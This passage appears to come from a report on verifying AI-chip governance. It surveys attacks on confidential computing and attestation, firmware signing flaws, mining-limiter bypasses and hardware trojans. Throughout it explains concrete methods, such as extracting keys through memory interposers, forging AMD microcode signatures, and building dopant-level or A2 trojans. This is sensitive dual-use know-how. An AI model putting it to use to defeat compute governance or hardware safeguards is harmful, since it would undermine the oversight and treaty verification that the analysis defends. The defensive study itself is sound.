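Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with the H100. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, explained that the GPU cannot provide it alone and has to work with a protected virtual machine on the host. The two connect as follows:

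1. The host starts the virtual machine and measures its software.
2. Nvidia's driver, running inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret session key with the GPU.
3. The GPU sends a signed report of its identity, firmware and settings, and the virtual machine has it checked.
4. If the report is in order, the two exchange data, encrypted with keys derived from the session key.
5. The distant customer asks the host for an attestation of the virtual machine, and relies on the software in it to have checked the GPU.

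The customer's confidence in the GPU therefore depends on the host's signature. If the owner can forge that signature, the "virtual machine" may be an ordinary program that never checked the GPU.

### Why repeated ciphertext gives secrets away

Intel and AMD server processors encrypt each 128-bit block of memory as

C = E(K, a, m),

where K is the key, a is the block's address, m is the data and C is the resulting ciphertext. As long as the key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Someone watching the bus can't decrypt a block directly but can see when an earlier value returns. If a program stores a yes or no at a fixed address, only two ciphertexts ever appear there, and a watcher who has learned which is which can read every later answer.

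The same weakness can reveal the nonce of an ECDSA signature, and therefore the private key. To save time, signing software often splits the nonce into short pieces and prepares a table with one entry for each value a piece can take. With four-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit nonce has 64 pieces. The watcher records the ciphertexts as the software fills the table, then notes which one reappears for each piece. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key this way from a single signing operation. The ciphertexts are exact digital values, so the watcher doesn't have to average out noise, as an attacker using power analysis does.

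### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a DIMM and its slot.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Protection defeated | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the interposer does | Listens | Redirects addresses | Listens |
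| Equipment cost | Up to about $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | Memory slot | Limited access to the motherboard | Memory slot and control of the operating system |
| Result | SGX attestation keys | Reading and writing of SGX memory; corruption or replay of encrypted memory | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from programs on AMD machines |

Battering RAM works differently from the other two. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the start-up checks. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer silently redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls, the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). The attacker can copy encrypted blocks and later put old ones back. Intel and AMD had released software fixes for the team's earlier attack, BadRAM, but Battering RAM got around them, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university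 where part of the team works.

TEE.fail took more preparation. Intel requires at least eight DIMMs for SGX and TDX, which gives 16 memory channels with DDR5, and Chuang and colleagues could watch only one. They worked out how the processor distributes addresses over the DIMMs, then modified the operating system so that it placed the data they wanted on the watched channel. They also had to force the processor to fetch that data from the DIMM instead of from its on-die memory. The owner of a governed chip controls the operating system anyway, so none of this is an obstacle.

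The attack worked on a machine that Intel's own service rated as fully up to date. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, listed the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the affected DDR5 platforms. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the traffic with outdated second-hand instruments. They noted that earlier work had priced such a setup at around $170,000. An estimate of an attack's cost may therefore reflect only how the first team did it.

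One of their targets was Secret Network, a blockchain service that runs private contracts inside SGX and gave every participating machine the same master key. The team extracted a private key from one machine and used it to obtain the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network. A governed fleet that shared one key for its usage reports would have the same weakness.

### Did the attackers take a GPU key?

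Chuang and colleagues also defeated Nvidia's confidential computing, though they don't describe extracting any GPU keys. They used the stolen Intel key to forge a report that a protected virtual machine was running, then presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one for shared programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while their work ran without any TEE protection.

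SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* correctly states that extracted attestation keys can be used to compromise Nvidia's system, but readers could wrongly infer that the attack extracts the H100's own identity key. That key is in fuses on the GPU die. Gu and colleagues report that, according to Nvidia's patents, only one security processor on the die can read it. A device that monitors the host's memory would not see it.

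A stolen GPU key works on any computer, but a borrowed attestation requires a real GPU to sign each answer under its own identity. If that GPU is far away, a timed check will show the delay. If it answers for two servers, a verifier that records identities will see the same one twice. Borrowing therefore doesn't let the state in the running example remove 1,000 accelerators and still make them appear to be in place.

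Suppose the agreement relies instead on a safeguard that runs on the host, such as a logging program in a protected virtual machine on each server that records what the accelerators are used for. At eight accelerators per server, 1,000 accelerators fill 125 servers. If the inspecting body accepts a valid Intel signature from any machine, the state can forge all 125 logs with one extracted key. If each log must be signed by the processor listed for that server, the state needs a key from every server. Even if each extraction took a full day, the state could finish in 25 days using five workbenches and about $5,000 of equipment. It could then remove the interposers and replace the DIMMs, leaving little for an inspector to find.

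### What the vendors promised

Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as flaws in their products. Intel classed WireTap and Battering RAM as outside the protection its memory encryption offers, citing its own 2021 paper, and said it would not list them in the public register of vulnerabilities. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) stated that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

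Nvidia's statements are harder to reconcile. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a company white paper for early users, sets out a threat model that covers "basic physical attacks" but excludes "sophisticated" ones. One of its three main goals is that interposers on buses such as DDR memory and PCIe, the link between host and GPU, "cannot leak data or code".

Nvidia could meet that goal on the PCIe link, where it designed the encryption. The DDR memory is part of the host, and the same white paper leaves its protection to the processor makers. Intel and AMD had already declared attacks of this kind out of scope, so Nvidia's goal depended on protection that neither company guaranteed.

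Marketing material made stronger claims. Nvidia's *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing*, a blog post also from 2023, said that a TEE blocks access even by "anyone with physical access to the servers". Vast.ai, a marketplace for renting GPUs, made nearly the same promise in *Absolute Security with NVIDIA Confidential Computing*.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replied to the vendors' defence that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to address. He has a point about what customers were led to expect. But the processor makers' technical documents did exclude physical attacks, and Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that server TEEs were designed for data centres whose operator provides the physical security. In the running example the operator is the state, so a designer should assume that the state controls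 the host.

### Making the ciphertext change

The most direct remedy is to encrypt the same data differently each time it is written. Intel's SGX for personal computers did this by changing an input to the encryption on every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this method on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

Counters need more space and more checks as memory grows. If each 64-byte line of memory needs an 8-byte counter, the counters for 1 TB take up about 128 GB. They have to be stored in the same exposed memory, so the owner could put back an old counter together with the old data. To prevent this, the processor checks each group of counters against a higher-level counter, and so on up to a single value on the die. With eight counters in each group, this takes 8 levels for 512 MB and 12 for 1 TB, and every level can require another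 memory access.

The cheaper measures now available each leave a gap:

- An integrity tag is a short code that the processor calculates from the data with a secret key, so that it can detect altered data. Intel says its integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, can provide additional protection against attacks such as Battering RAM. It does nothing against a device that only listens.
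- AMD's Ciphertext Hiding stops other software from reading the encrypted memory. TEE.fail worked with it switched on, because the ciphertext still travels over the bus.
- Software can add a changing number to each block before the processor encrypts it. If that number fills half the block, the protected data takes up twice as much memory. The Hacker News reported that such countermeasures are likely to be expensive.

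Even perfect encryption of the data would leave the addresses visible. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can learn a good deal from which addresses a program uses and in what order. Signing software that looks up one table entry for each piece of the nonce could reveal the nonce this way, unless it reads the whole table every time.

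The PCIe link avoids most of this overhead because it has a processor at each end. Nertney explains that both sides count the messages and mix the count into the encryption, so the same message looks different each time it is sent, and a replayed one fails. Ordinary memory chips can't keep these counts, so the host has to store them all. *YAVIN* (2026), a research proposal, would add trusted logic to the memory so that both ends could authenticate traffic over an untrusted bus, but this would require new memory chips.

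None of this will help servers already in use. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption engine in current processors with an update. In September, *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concluded that waiting for robust hardware fixes was not realistic.

### Revoking keys and listing machines

A vendor can revoke a stolen attestation key only after someone discovers the theft, and a state that wants to stay in an agreement will not publish the key or use it carelessly. Revocation also doesn't fix the weakness that exposed the key, so the owner can extract any new key the server receives.

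Other responses try to establish who controls a machine. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages, and verifiers accept only those processors. Each check takes about five milliseconds. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work in much the same way, and AMD has a key that ties a machine's attestation to a particular cloud company. These measures suit a customer who trusts Microsoft's data centres but not machines kept by strangers. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, and a state that owns the fleet has that access.

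An inspecting body could still list every processor in the declared data centres, and the state would then need a key from each of the 125 servers. This would add weeks of work but would not stop the state.

Attacks in 2026 also went beyond the memory bus. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attack first gained control of the AMD Secure Processor through a flaw in how it decrypts firmware, then got past the access controls on the fuses. Buhren and Krachenfels had needed a voltage glitch to reach secrets of this kind. With a software attack, an owner does not need a workbench and could run it across a data centre.

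### Keeping secrets off the bus

A signing key needs very little memory, so a designer can keep it, and every calculation that uses it, on the die. TEE.fail offers some evidence that this protects the key from attacks on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's attestation key, which passed through main memory because an ordinary SGX program did the signing. On AMD machines, a separate security processor handles attestation, and the keys they extracted came from a program inside the virtual machine. The Milan attack shows that on-die storage has its own weaknesses, but an attacker listening on the memory bus can't exploit them.

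A large AI model will not fit on the processor die, so its protection depends on where the memory is. The H100's memory stacks are inside the GPU's package, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections between memory and die in a laboratory. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia considered this so impractical that it left the memory unencrypted and relied on access controls. That choice is defensible against a dishonest cloud employee, but a state with failure-analysis laboratories might manage the probing. It could then read the data unencrypted, possibly including keys that protect traffic between the host and the GPU.

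### Attestation without the host

For a governed chip, the most useful remedy is to verify the accelerator without trusting the host. The inspecting body would send a random number to the accelerator and check the accelerator's signature itself. The host would only relay the messages. It could delay or block them, but the inspecting body would notice a missing answer.

The H100 already has most of what this takes, including its own identity key and signed reports that include a fresh random number. To prevent borrowing, the body would also have to agree on the session key directly with the GPU and tie that key to the signed report. The owner could still relay the exchange to and from a GPU elsewhere, but could not read or alter the messages.

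The usage counter, the licence check and the timed reply to a location check would all have to run on the accelerator. Nvidia's location service relies on the GPU's confidential-computing functions, so a buyer should ask whether the GPU or software on the host signs the timed reply. If the owner had the host's key, only a reply signed by the host software would be compromised.

The accelerator can count operations, but it may not be able to determine whether they belong to a permitted job, because the host controls what runs and holds much of the information about why. Enforcing a rule about a computation's purpose may therefore require a trustworthy host, or a second processor in the same secure enclosure as the accelerator, as the flexHEG design proposes.

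Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes one of the company's newest systems, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack in which 72 GPUs, 36 of Nvidia's own Vera processors and the links between them form one protected domain. This design no longer relies on Intel or AMD, so one company can answer for the whole chain. Before relying on it to resist attacks by the rack's owner, a buyer should ask Nvidia whether the Vera processors' memory encryption ever repeats a ciphertext, and whether Nvidia classes an interposer on that memory as a basic or a sophisticated attack.

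## Keeping firmware genuine and current

Safeguards that run on the accelerator depend on its firmware. For example, Ansari considers the H100's existing operation counters the weakest basis for a usage meter that must withstand a hostile owner, partly because firmware can access them.

Chip makers have four controls to keep firmware genuine and current. The table's last column assumes that the owner has not stolen the device key.

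| Control | How it fails | What a later check might show |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent boot code checks the first piece of firmware | It has a flaw that nobody can patch after sale | Possibly nothing, because the attacker's code runs before anything measures it |
| The chip accepts only signed firmware | The signature check is weak, or somebody steals the signing key | Firmware that the maker never published |
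| A one-way counter in fuses bars old versions | The owner never installs the update that raises it, or the counter is outside the chip | A version older than the current one |
| The maker revokes a stolen signing key | The owner keeps the revocation from reaching the chip | A chip that still trusts the old key |

### The boot flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1

Even the maker cannot rewrite a chip's permanent boot code after sale. This became a problem for Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch games console. *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) described a flaw in the chip's recovery mode, which lets a factory repair a dead device over USB. Recovery mode accepts only signed commands, but it handles ordinary USB requests before it checks any signature. For some of these requests, the boot code copied as much data as the connected computer requested, even if the correct answer was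 much shorter. The excess data overwrote the memory that determines what the processor runs next, so an attacker could take control without a valid signature.

The attack needed only physical access, a computer and a cable. It worked before the chip locked its fuses, so it also exposed the keys stored in them. A second team, fail0verflow, found the same flaw and described it in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*. The attacker has to repeat the attack each time the console starts, but existing software on the console cannot detect it if the attacker leaves the built-in storage unchanged.

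Nvidia had designed the chip to correct mistakes in its boot code with small patches stored in fuses, but the factory blocked access to those fuses when it prepared each device for sale. Temkin therefore had no fix to suggest for devices that customers already owned. Four years later, Lu (2022), in *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit*, used the flaw to repair an Nvidia media player, a repair that would otherwise have required a signing key that only Nvidia held.

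Several groups seem to have found the flaw independently, including one that said it would sell the attack. A state could find such a flaw too, and would have good reason to keep it secret. The best defence is to keep the permanent code very short and put anything complicated, such as USB, in firmware that the maker can replace. A designer could also let the chip accept signed patches to its boot code after sale, but this would make the signing key even more valuable to a thief. Temkin believed the next Tegra, the X2, did not have the flaw, though Bittner and colleagues later got past its boot code with a voltage glitch.

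### The weak signature check in AMD's processors

A signature covers a short fingerprint of the firmware, so the check is safe only if nobody can make a second file with the same fingerprint. AMD got this wrong for its microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor carries out programs. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the explanation from Google, whose researchers found the flaw.

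AMD calculated the fingerprint with CMAC, a function designed for parties who share a secret key. In simplified form, CMAC reads the file one block at a time and updates a running value

xᵢ = E(K, xᵢ₋₁ XOR mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the block, K is the secret key and E is encryption. The final value is the fingerprint. Someone who knows K can change the earlier blocks, calculate the new running value x′ᵢ₋₁, and then choose the next block as

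m′ᵢ = mᵢ XOR xᵢ₋₁ XOR x′ᵢ₋₁.

This brings the running value back to xᵢ, and the old signature fits the altered file.

Every AMD processor needed the same key to check a microcode update, so an attacker had to extract it from only one. Google's researchers found the key in an old Zen 1 processor. It was an example printed in a public US standard, and AMD had reused it until at least the Zen 4 generation. The researchers could forge microcode and even make a false public key with the same fingerprint as AMD's. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* reported that AMD later added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors. AMD says the attack requires administrator rights, but a machine's owner already has those.

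AMD's fix replaces the fingerprint function, and the AMD Secure Processor installs the new function before the main processor cores can load a forged update. A protected virtual machine can use the attestation report to confirm that the fix is in place. A designer can avoid the problem by using a standard hash function, which calculates a fingerprint without a secret key.

### Stolen signing keys

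Even a sound signature check will accept malicious firmware if the attacker has the maker's private key. In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems. It leaked two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign programs and drivers (the software through which an operating system controls a GPU). HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* gave their expiry dates as 2014 and 2018.

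The certificates could still be misused after they expired. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) reported that at least two files that did not come from Nvidia already carried an Nvidia signature. Windows still accepted the older certificate because Microsoft's rules allowed drivers signed with certain certificates issued before 29 July 2015. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) expected Microsoft to revoke the certificates soon. Until then, administrators had to block them on their own machines.

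Windows uses these certificates to verify drivers, but the GPU's boot check relies on different keys. If somebody stole one of those boot keys, the maker would have to get the revocation to every chip. A chip can store the fingerprints of several public keys, with a fuse to cancel each one. After a theft, the maker signs an update with a spare key, and installing the update burns the fuse for the stolen key. But the owner decides whether the chip receives that update. In Petrie's off-switch design, the public key is part of the wiring, so nobody could cancel it unless the designer had built in a spare and a way to switch to it.

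The Nvidia theft came to light because the thieves publicised it and others used the certificates on malware. A state would use a stolen key only on its own chips. The maker could make such use detectable by publishing the fingerprint of every firmware version it signs. If a chip then attested to firmware not on the list, the inspecting body would know something was wrong. The maker can also make theft harder by keeping the key in an offline security module and requiring several people to approve each signature.

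### Old firmware with a valid signature

A counter stored in fuses can prevent rollback, because the boot code rejects any firmware version numbered below the counter. Once a new version has started properly, the chip blows more fuses to raise the counter to that version's number. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so the owner can't lower the counter. At one fuse per step, 64 fuses would allow monthly increases for more than five years.

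If the counter is in flash memory on the board instead, the owner can copy the memory before an update and write the copy back afterwards. Signing the counter doesn't prevent this, because the old value also had a valid signature. If the counter uses fuses and the board supplies the voltage that burns them, the owner can cut that supply to keep the counter from increasing. The boot code should therefore read the counter after each attempted increase and stop if it has not changed.

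An owner can defeat even a sound anti-rollback counter by never installing the update that would raise it. Each published fix also helps attackers find the flaw in chips that haven't been updated. News of the microcode flaw in AMD's Zen processors leaked in January 2025 because the fix appeared on an Asus update page, according to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*.

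Old firmware can stay in use for a long time even without a hostile owner. AMD sent its fix to customers in December 2024, but a complete repair requires new start-up firmware (a BIOS) from each machine's manufacturer. In April 2026, Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) still covered machines with an old BIOS, which can't load the latest microcode because they can't verify its new signature format. If an older operating system tries to load it anyway, the processor may fall back to the version in the old BIOS. To address this, AMD has updated operating systems load the last compatible version, from October 2025.

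A verifier can detect a rollback if it records the highest firmware version each chip has reported, but it may miss a chip that runs old firmware only between checks.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining was a public test of a restriction that many owners wanted to remove. Miners were buying graphics cards designed for gamers and earning money by having them repeat a calculation. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that drivers for the new RTX 3060 would detect mining of Ethereum, a leading cryptocurrency, and cut its speed by about half. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* reported Nvidia's claim that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented users from removing the limit.

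| Date | Event | Mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases a driver without the complete limit | 100% on the RTX 3060 in some set-ups |
| May 2021 | Nvidia extends the limit to newly made cards of other models | About 50% |
| August 2021 | NiceHash, a mining-software company, announces a partial bypass | 70% |
| 7 May 2022 | NiceHash announces a full bypass for most cards | 100% |
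| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash announces a partial bypass for the two remaining models | 90% |
| October 2022 | Nvidia removes the limit | 100% |

The original mining limit on Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3060 lasted less than three weeks. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explained that Nvidia had given developers a test driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limit. The cards accepted it because its signature was genuine. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies had already spread, and they had no expiry date. The damage was reduced because the driver ran only on Windows, while large miners preferred Linux, and because some other checks still worked.

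A version counter would not have stopped this driver at first, because it was newer than earlier drivers. To block it, Nvidia would have needed each card to accept a later version with a higher number, and miners had no reason to install one. It is safer to sign test versions with a separate key that chips sold to customers reject.

Nvidia then revised the limit. The new version held for about three months before NiceHash partially bypassed it, and for almost a year before NiceHash bypassed it fully. An outside team verified the full bypass, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* noted that NiceHash had not revealed its method. NiceHash may have broken the handshake or only found a way to mine that the detector didn't recognise. PC Gamer's *Nvidia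 kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) mentioned a simpler trick, mining Ethereum and another currency at the same time. By the time Nvidia removed the limit, Ethereum had stopped using mining.

The miners had a strong motive to remove the limit. Smith put the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at about $5 a day. If the limit halved that, removing it from 10,000 cards would have been worth about $9 million a year. Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia remove the limit, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security and attack* (2022).

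A state could spend far more than the miners and could attack the silicon as well as the software. But the mining limit was an easier target than a licence check, because it had to pick out one kind of calculation, while a licence check can block all of them. Miners could also cheat openly, because nobody inspected their cards. Nvidia therefore learned of each bypass and could revise the limit on new cards, whereas a state would keep its method secret.

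For these reasons, the 14 months between the launch and the full bypass are weak evidence of how long a governed chip would resist a state. Nvidia's release error is more relevant, because the owners needed no skill to benefit from it. A state could save every signed firmware version it received, including test versions, and search them for one without a working licence check.

### The choice for chips kept offline

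The security module that CNAS proposed would require users to install each firmware fix. This is harder for users who have good reasons to keep their chips offline. For example, the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for AI companies to disconnect their most sensitive networks from all outside networks. The designer of a chip for such users has to either accept old firmware or let the chip's authorization expire.

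If the chip accepts old firmware, the owner can exploit a known flaw for as long as the chip works. Making firmware expire limits that time, but a breakdown at the issuer, a war or a political dispute could then cut off users who have done nothing wrong. AMD chose to accept old firmware when it let machines with an old BIOS keep running the last compatible version.

Shorter authorizations limit how long chips can run after the issuer stops renewing them, but make the chips more vulnerable to interruptions in renewal. Suppose authorizations last 90 days and the chips' renewal dates are evenly spread. If the issuer stops renewing them, each chip will run for another 45 days on average, and the 100,000 accelerators in the running example will provide another 4.5 million chip-days. Seven-day authorizations would reduce this to 350,000 chip-days, but the issuer would have to deliver 5.2 million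 renewals a year instead of about 400,000, and a one-week interruption would stop every chip.

Offline chips can still receive licence renewals, because a licence is a short message that a courier can bring in with a firmware update. If each licence must be tied to a fresh random number from the chip, the courier must also carry those numbers out, and staff at a high-security site will want to inspect anything that leaves. A neutral party could hold reserve licences in case the issuer fails.

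Licence expiry stops a chip only if its licence check still works. If a flaw in old firmware lets the owner skip the check, the chip will keep running after its licence expires. The designer should therefore build the check and its counter into fixed circuits that firmware cannot alter.

In the running example, tolerating old firmware is reasonable if inspectors visit at least every 90 days, read each chip's firmware version and make sure updates are installed. The state wants to stay in the agreement, so it has a reason to let inspectors do this. In the open variant, the state will refuse any update that restricts it, so the chips need an expiry date from the start. Buyers should know before they sign that a chip may stop working if its renewal doesn't arrive.

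## Checking for hardware trojans and counterfeit parts

A licence check in fixed circuits protects a chip only if the factory built those circuits as designed. Attestation will not normally reveal a hardware trojan, which is a hidden, malicious change made to a circuit during design, manufacture or assembly.

The verifier of an agreement fears that the state will present altered accelerators, or decoys in place of ones it has moved. The owner's concern is that the supplier hid something in genuine chips, such as a switch that disables them in a crisis.

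If the state designs and makes its own accelerators, inspectors have to confirm that the chips match the claimed design and that the design itself contains no backdoor, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The state might also misuse its power to sign firmware, or give false performance figures. Inspectors could check the figures roughly by comparing the chips with known ones, or precisely by scanning the chips' layers.

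### Where an attacker can change a part

Designers describe a chip's circuits in code, often including blocks licensed from other companies. Software turns the code into logic gates, and engineers arrange and connect them. The factory makes the chip from the resulting layout file, which specifies the exact shape of every layer.

| Stage | Who could make the change | Example | What might reveal it |
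|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Supplier of a licensed block, employee, hacker | A secret command that switches off the licence check | Review of the design |
| Fabrication | Factory | An extra gate, or transistors that no longer switch | Images of the chip compared with the layout file |
| Packaging | Packaging company | A different die in a genuine-looking package | Device key check, opened samples |
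| Shipping | Anyone who handles the chips | A copy in place of the original | Device key check, registry |
| Board and repair | Owner, repair shop | An added wire, or an older accelerator with a new label | Board inspection, performance test |

NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of trojans mainly in design and manufacturing. A state that buys foreign accelerators can reach those stages only through insiders or hacking, so it is more likely to alter the package or the board. A state that makes its own accelerators controls every stage.

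Such a state could also copy a foreign design and leave out the licence check. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Forte and Chakraborty, 2018) lists two ways to steal a design: reverse-engineering the chip completely or obtaining a copy of the files.

### Trojans made by changing the doping

Chip factories dope silicon, which means adding small amounts of other elements to control how it conducts electricity. Current is carried by electrons in n-type silicon and by the gaps left by missing electrons in p-type silicon. A transistor works only if each of its regions is the right type.

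*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni et al., 2013) showed that swapping the dopant types in a gate's transistors can give the gate a fixed output. The simplest example was an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. One of its transistors connects the output to the supply voltage, and the other connects it to ground. The swap makes the first connection permanent and cuts off the second. The inverter then always outputs 1, but its wires and transistor outlines look unchanged.

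The team applied this to the published design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, without altering a real Intel chip. The generator's last stage calculates

output = AES(k, c),

where k and c are 128-bit values that should both be random. The trojan fixes every bit of k and all but n bits of c. With n = 32, the output still passes the standard statistical tests, because AES scrambles whatever it receives. But there are now only 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible outputs. The chip's self-test feeds in a fixed input and compares a short checksum of the result with a stored one, so the attacker can choose the fixed bits to make the two match.

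A trojan that fixes some of the bits in a random number generator would be a serious flaw in a governed chip that used the generator for its ECDSA nonces. Someone who knew the fixed bits could try every possible nonce against one public signature and calculate the device key. A state could use the trojan to copy its own chips' keys, and a supplier could use it to read a customer's encrypted traffic.

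Becker and colleagues also altered two gates in an AES circuit designed to hide its power use. The circuit still gave correct answers and resisted many common side-channel attacks, but its power use revealed the key to anyone who knew about the change.

In 2013, researchers thought that comparing chip images with the layout would probably miss trojans made by changing the doping of transistors. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, removed the layers of a test chip down to the contacts just above the transistors, and could then distinguish all the combinations of doping with an electron microscope. Finding doping trojans this way is laborious, because the contact layer needs up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer.

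In 2013, Becker and colleagues knew of no hardware trojan found outside academic research, but this is only weak reassurance because a successful trojan would stay hidden.

### One extra gate

A doping trojan can only modify existing circuits, so it is hard to keep dormant until a secret signal arrives. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) solve this problem in *A2* by adding a single analogue gate. They put the gate in an empty space in the layout of a simple open-source processor and had the processor made on a 65 nm process.

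The gate contains a small capacitor and a larger one. Each time a chosen wire switches, the small capacitor shares its charge with the larger one, whose voltage rises by

ΔV = C₁(V₀ − V) / (C₁ + C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are the small and large capacitances, V₀ is the supply voltage and V is the voltage already on the larger capacitor. The charge constantly leaks away. In normal use the wire rarely switches, so the voltage stays near zero. The attacker runs a program that switches the wire rapidly until the voltage passes a threshold, and the gate then changes a stored bit. If C₂ is ten times C₁, eight quick switches are enough to reach half the supply voltage, ignoring leakage. The manufactured gates needed between 7 and 14 on average.

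The bit gave an ordinary program full control of the test processor. An attacker could instead target the bit that records a valid licence in a governed chip. The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and five ordinary programs did not trigger it.

The gate measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres, or about 1/160,000 of the chip's area. In simulation, it used at most half a microwatt, while the processor used between 6 and 24 milliwatts, so measuring the chip's total power would not reveal it.

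Each of the defences that Yang and colleagues considered has a drawback:

- Filling all the empty space with test circuits leaves no room for an extra gate, but it makes the chip harder to wire and requires tests that cover every added circuit.
- Having a trusted factory add some of the wires does not stop A2, which alters a storage element in the part made by the untrusted factory. Splitting the chip at its lowest metal layer might stop it, but in 2016 nobody had shown that this was practical.
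- Trusted circuits could watch the rest of the chip for behaviour outside its specification. Yang and colleagues preferred this option, and Hou, He and colleagues (2018), in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*, later developed on-chip detection for analogue trojans. But a malicious factory could alter the watching circuits as well.

### Comparing the chip with its design

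Yang and colleagues doubted that microscope images would reveal their gate, because it looks much like any other. The gate is easier to find by comparing the images with the layout file, which shows that the space should be empty. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of comparison on four real chips.

The red team made ten changes to the layout file of each chip by adding or replacing "cells", the standard building blocks that contain one or a few gates. The blue team then had to find the differences between the files and the chips without knowing where the changes were. The researchers altered the files because they could not change finished chips, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

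The blue team ground and etched each chip from the back, then photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. The team's software looked for connections where the design file showed only filler, and compared each working cell with others of the same type.

| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | False alarms per 100,000 cells | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
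| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 1 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 1.6 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 25 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell. That is encouraging for finding trojans like A2, though the study did not test an analogue gate or changes to doping or the upper wires. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and the researchers expected better results from a clean room and a microscope made for imaging chips.

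A leading-edge accelerator is much harder to image. At 28 nm, the team took 36 hours to image just under one square millimetre. At that speed, one microscope would need 3.4 years for an 800-square-millimetre die. Fourteen microscopes could finish within the running example's 90 days, but smaller features would require more images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the same concern about speed, noting that modern chips can have up to 100 layers.

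At the 28 nm rate, an accelerator with 20 billion cells would also produce about five million false alarms. A security area with one million cells would produce about 245, which engineers could check by hand. This is a reason to keep the security circuits in one small area. Inspectors would have more to examine in Petrie's off-switch design, which spreads its blocks across the die.

The comparison can't find a trojan that was already in the layout file, and it requires the chip maker to share one of its most valuable secrets. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) proposed neutral verification bodies and ways to share data without exposing trade secrets. They surveyed attacks from design through manufacturing, concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection, and recommended combining several, with the strictest checks for the most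 critical chips.

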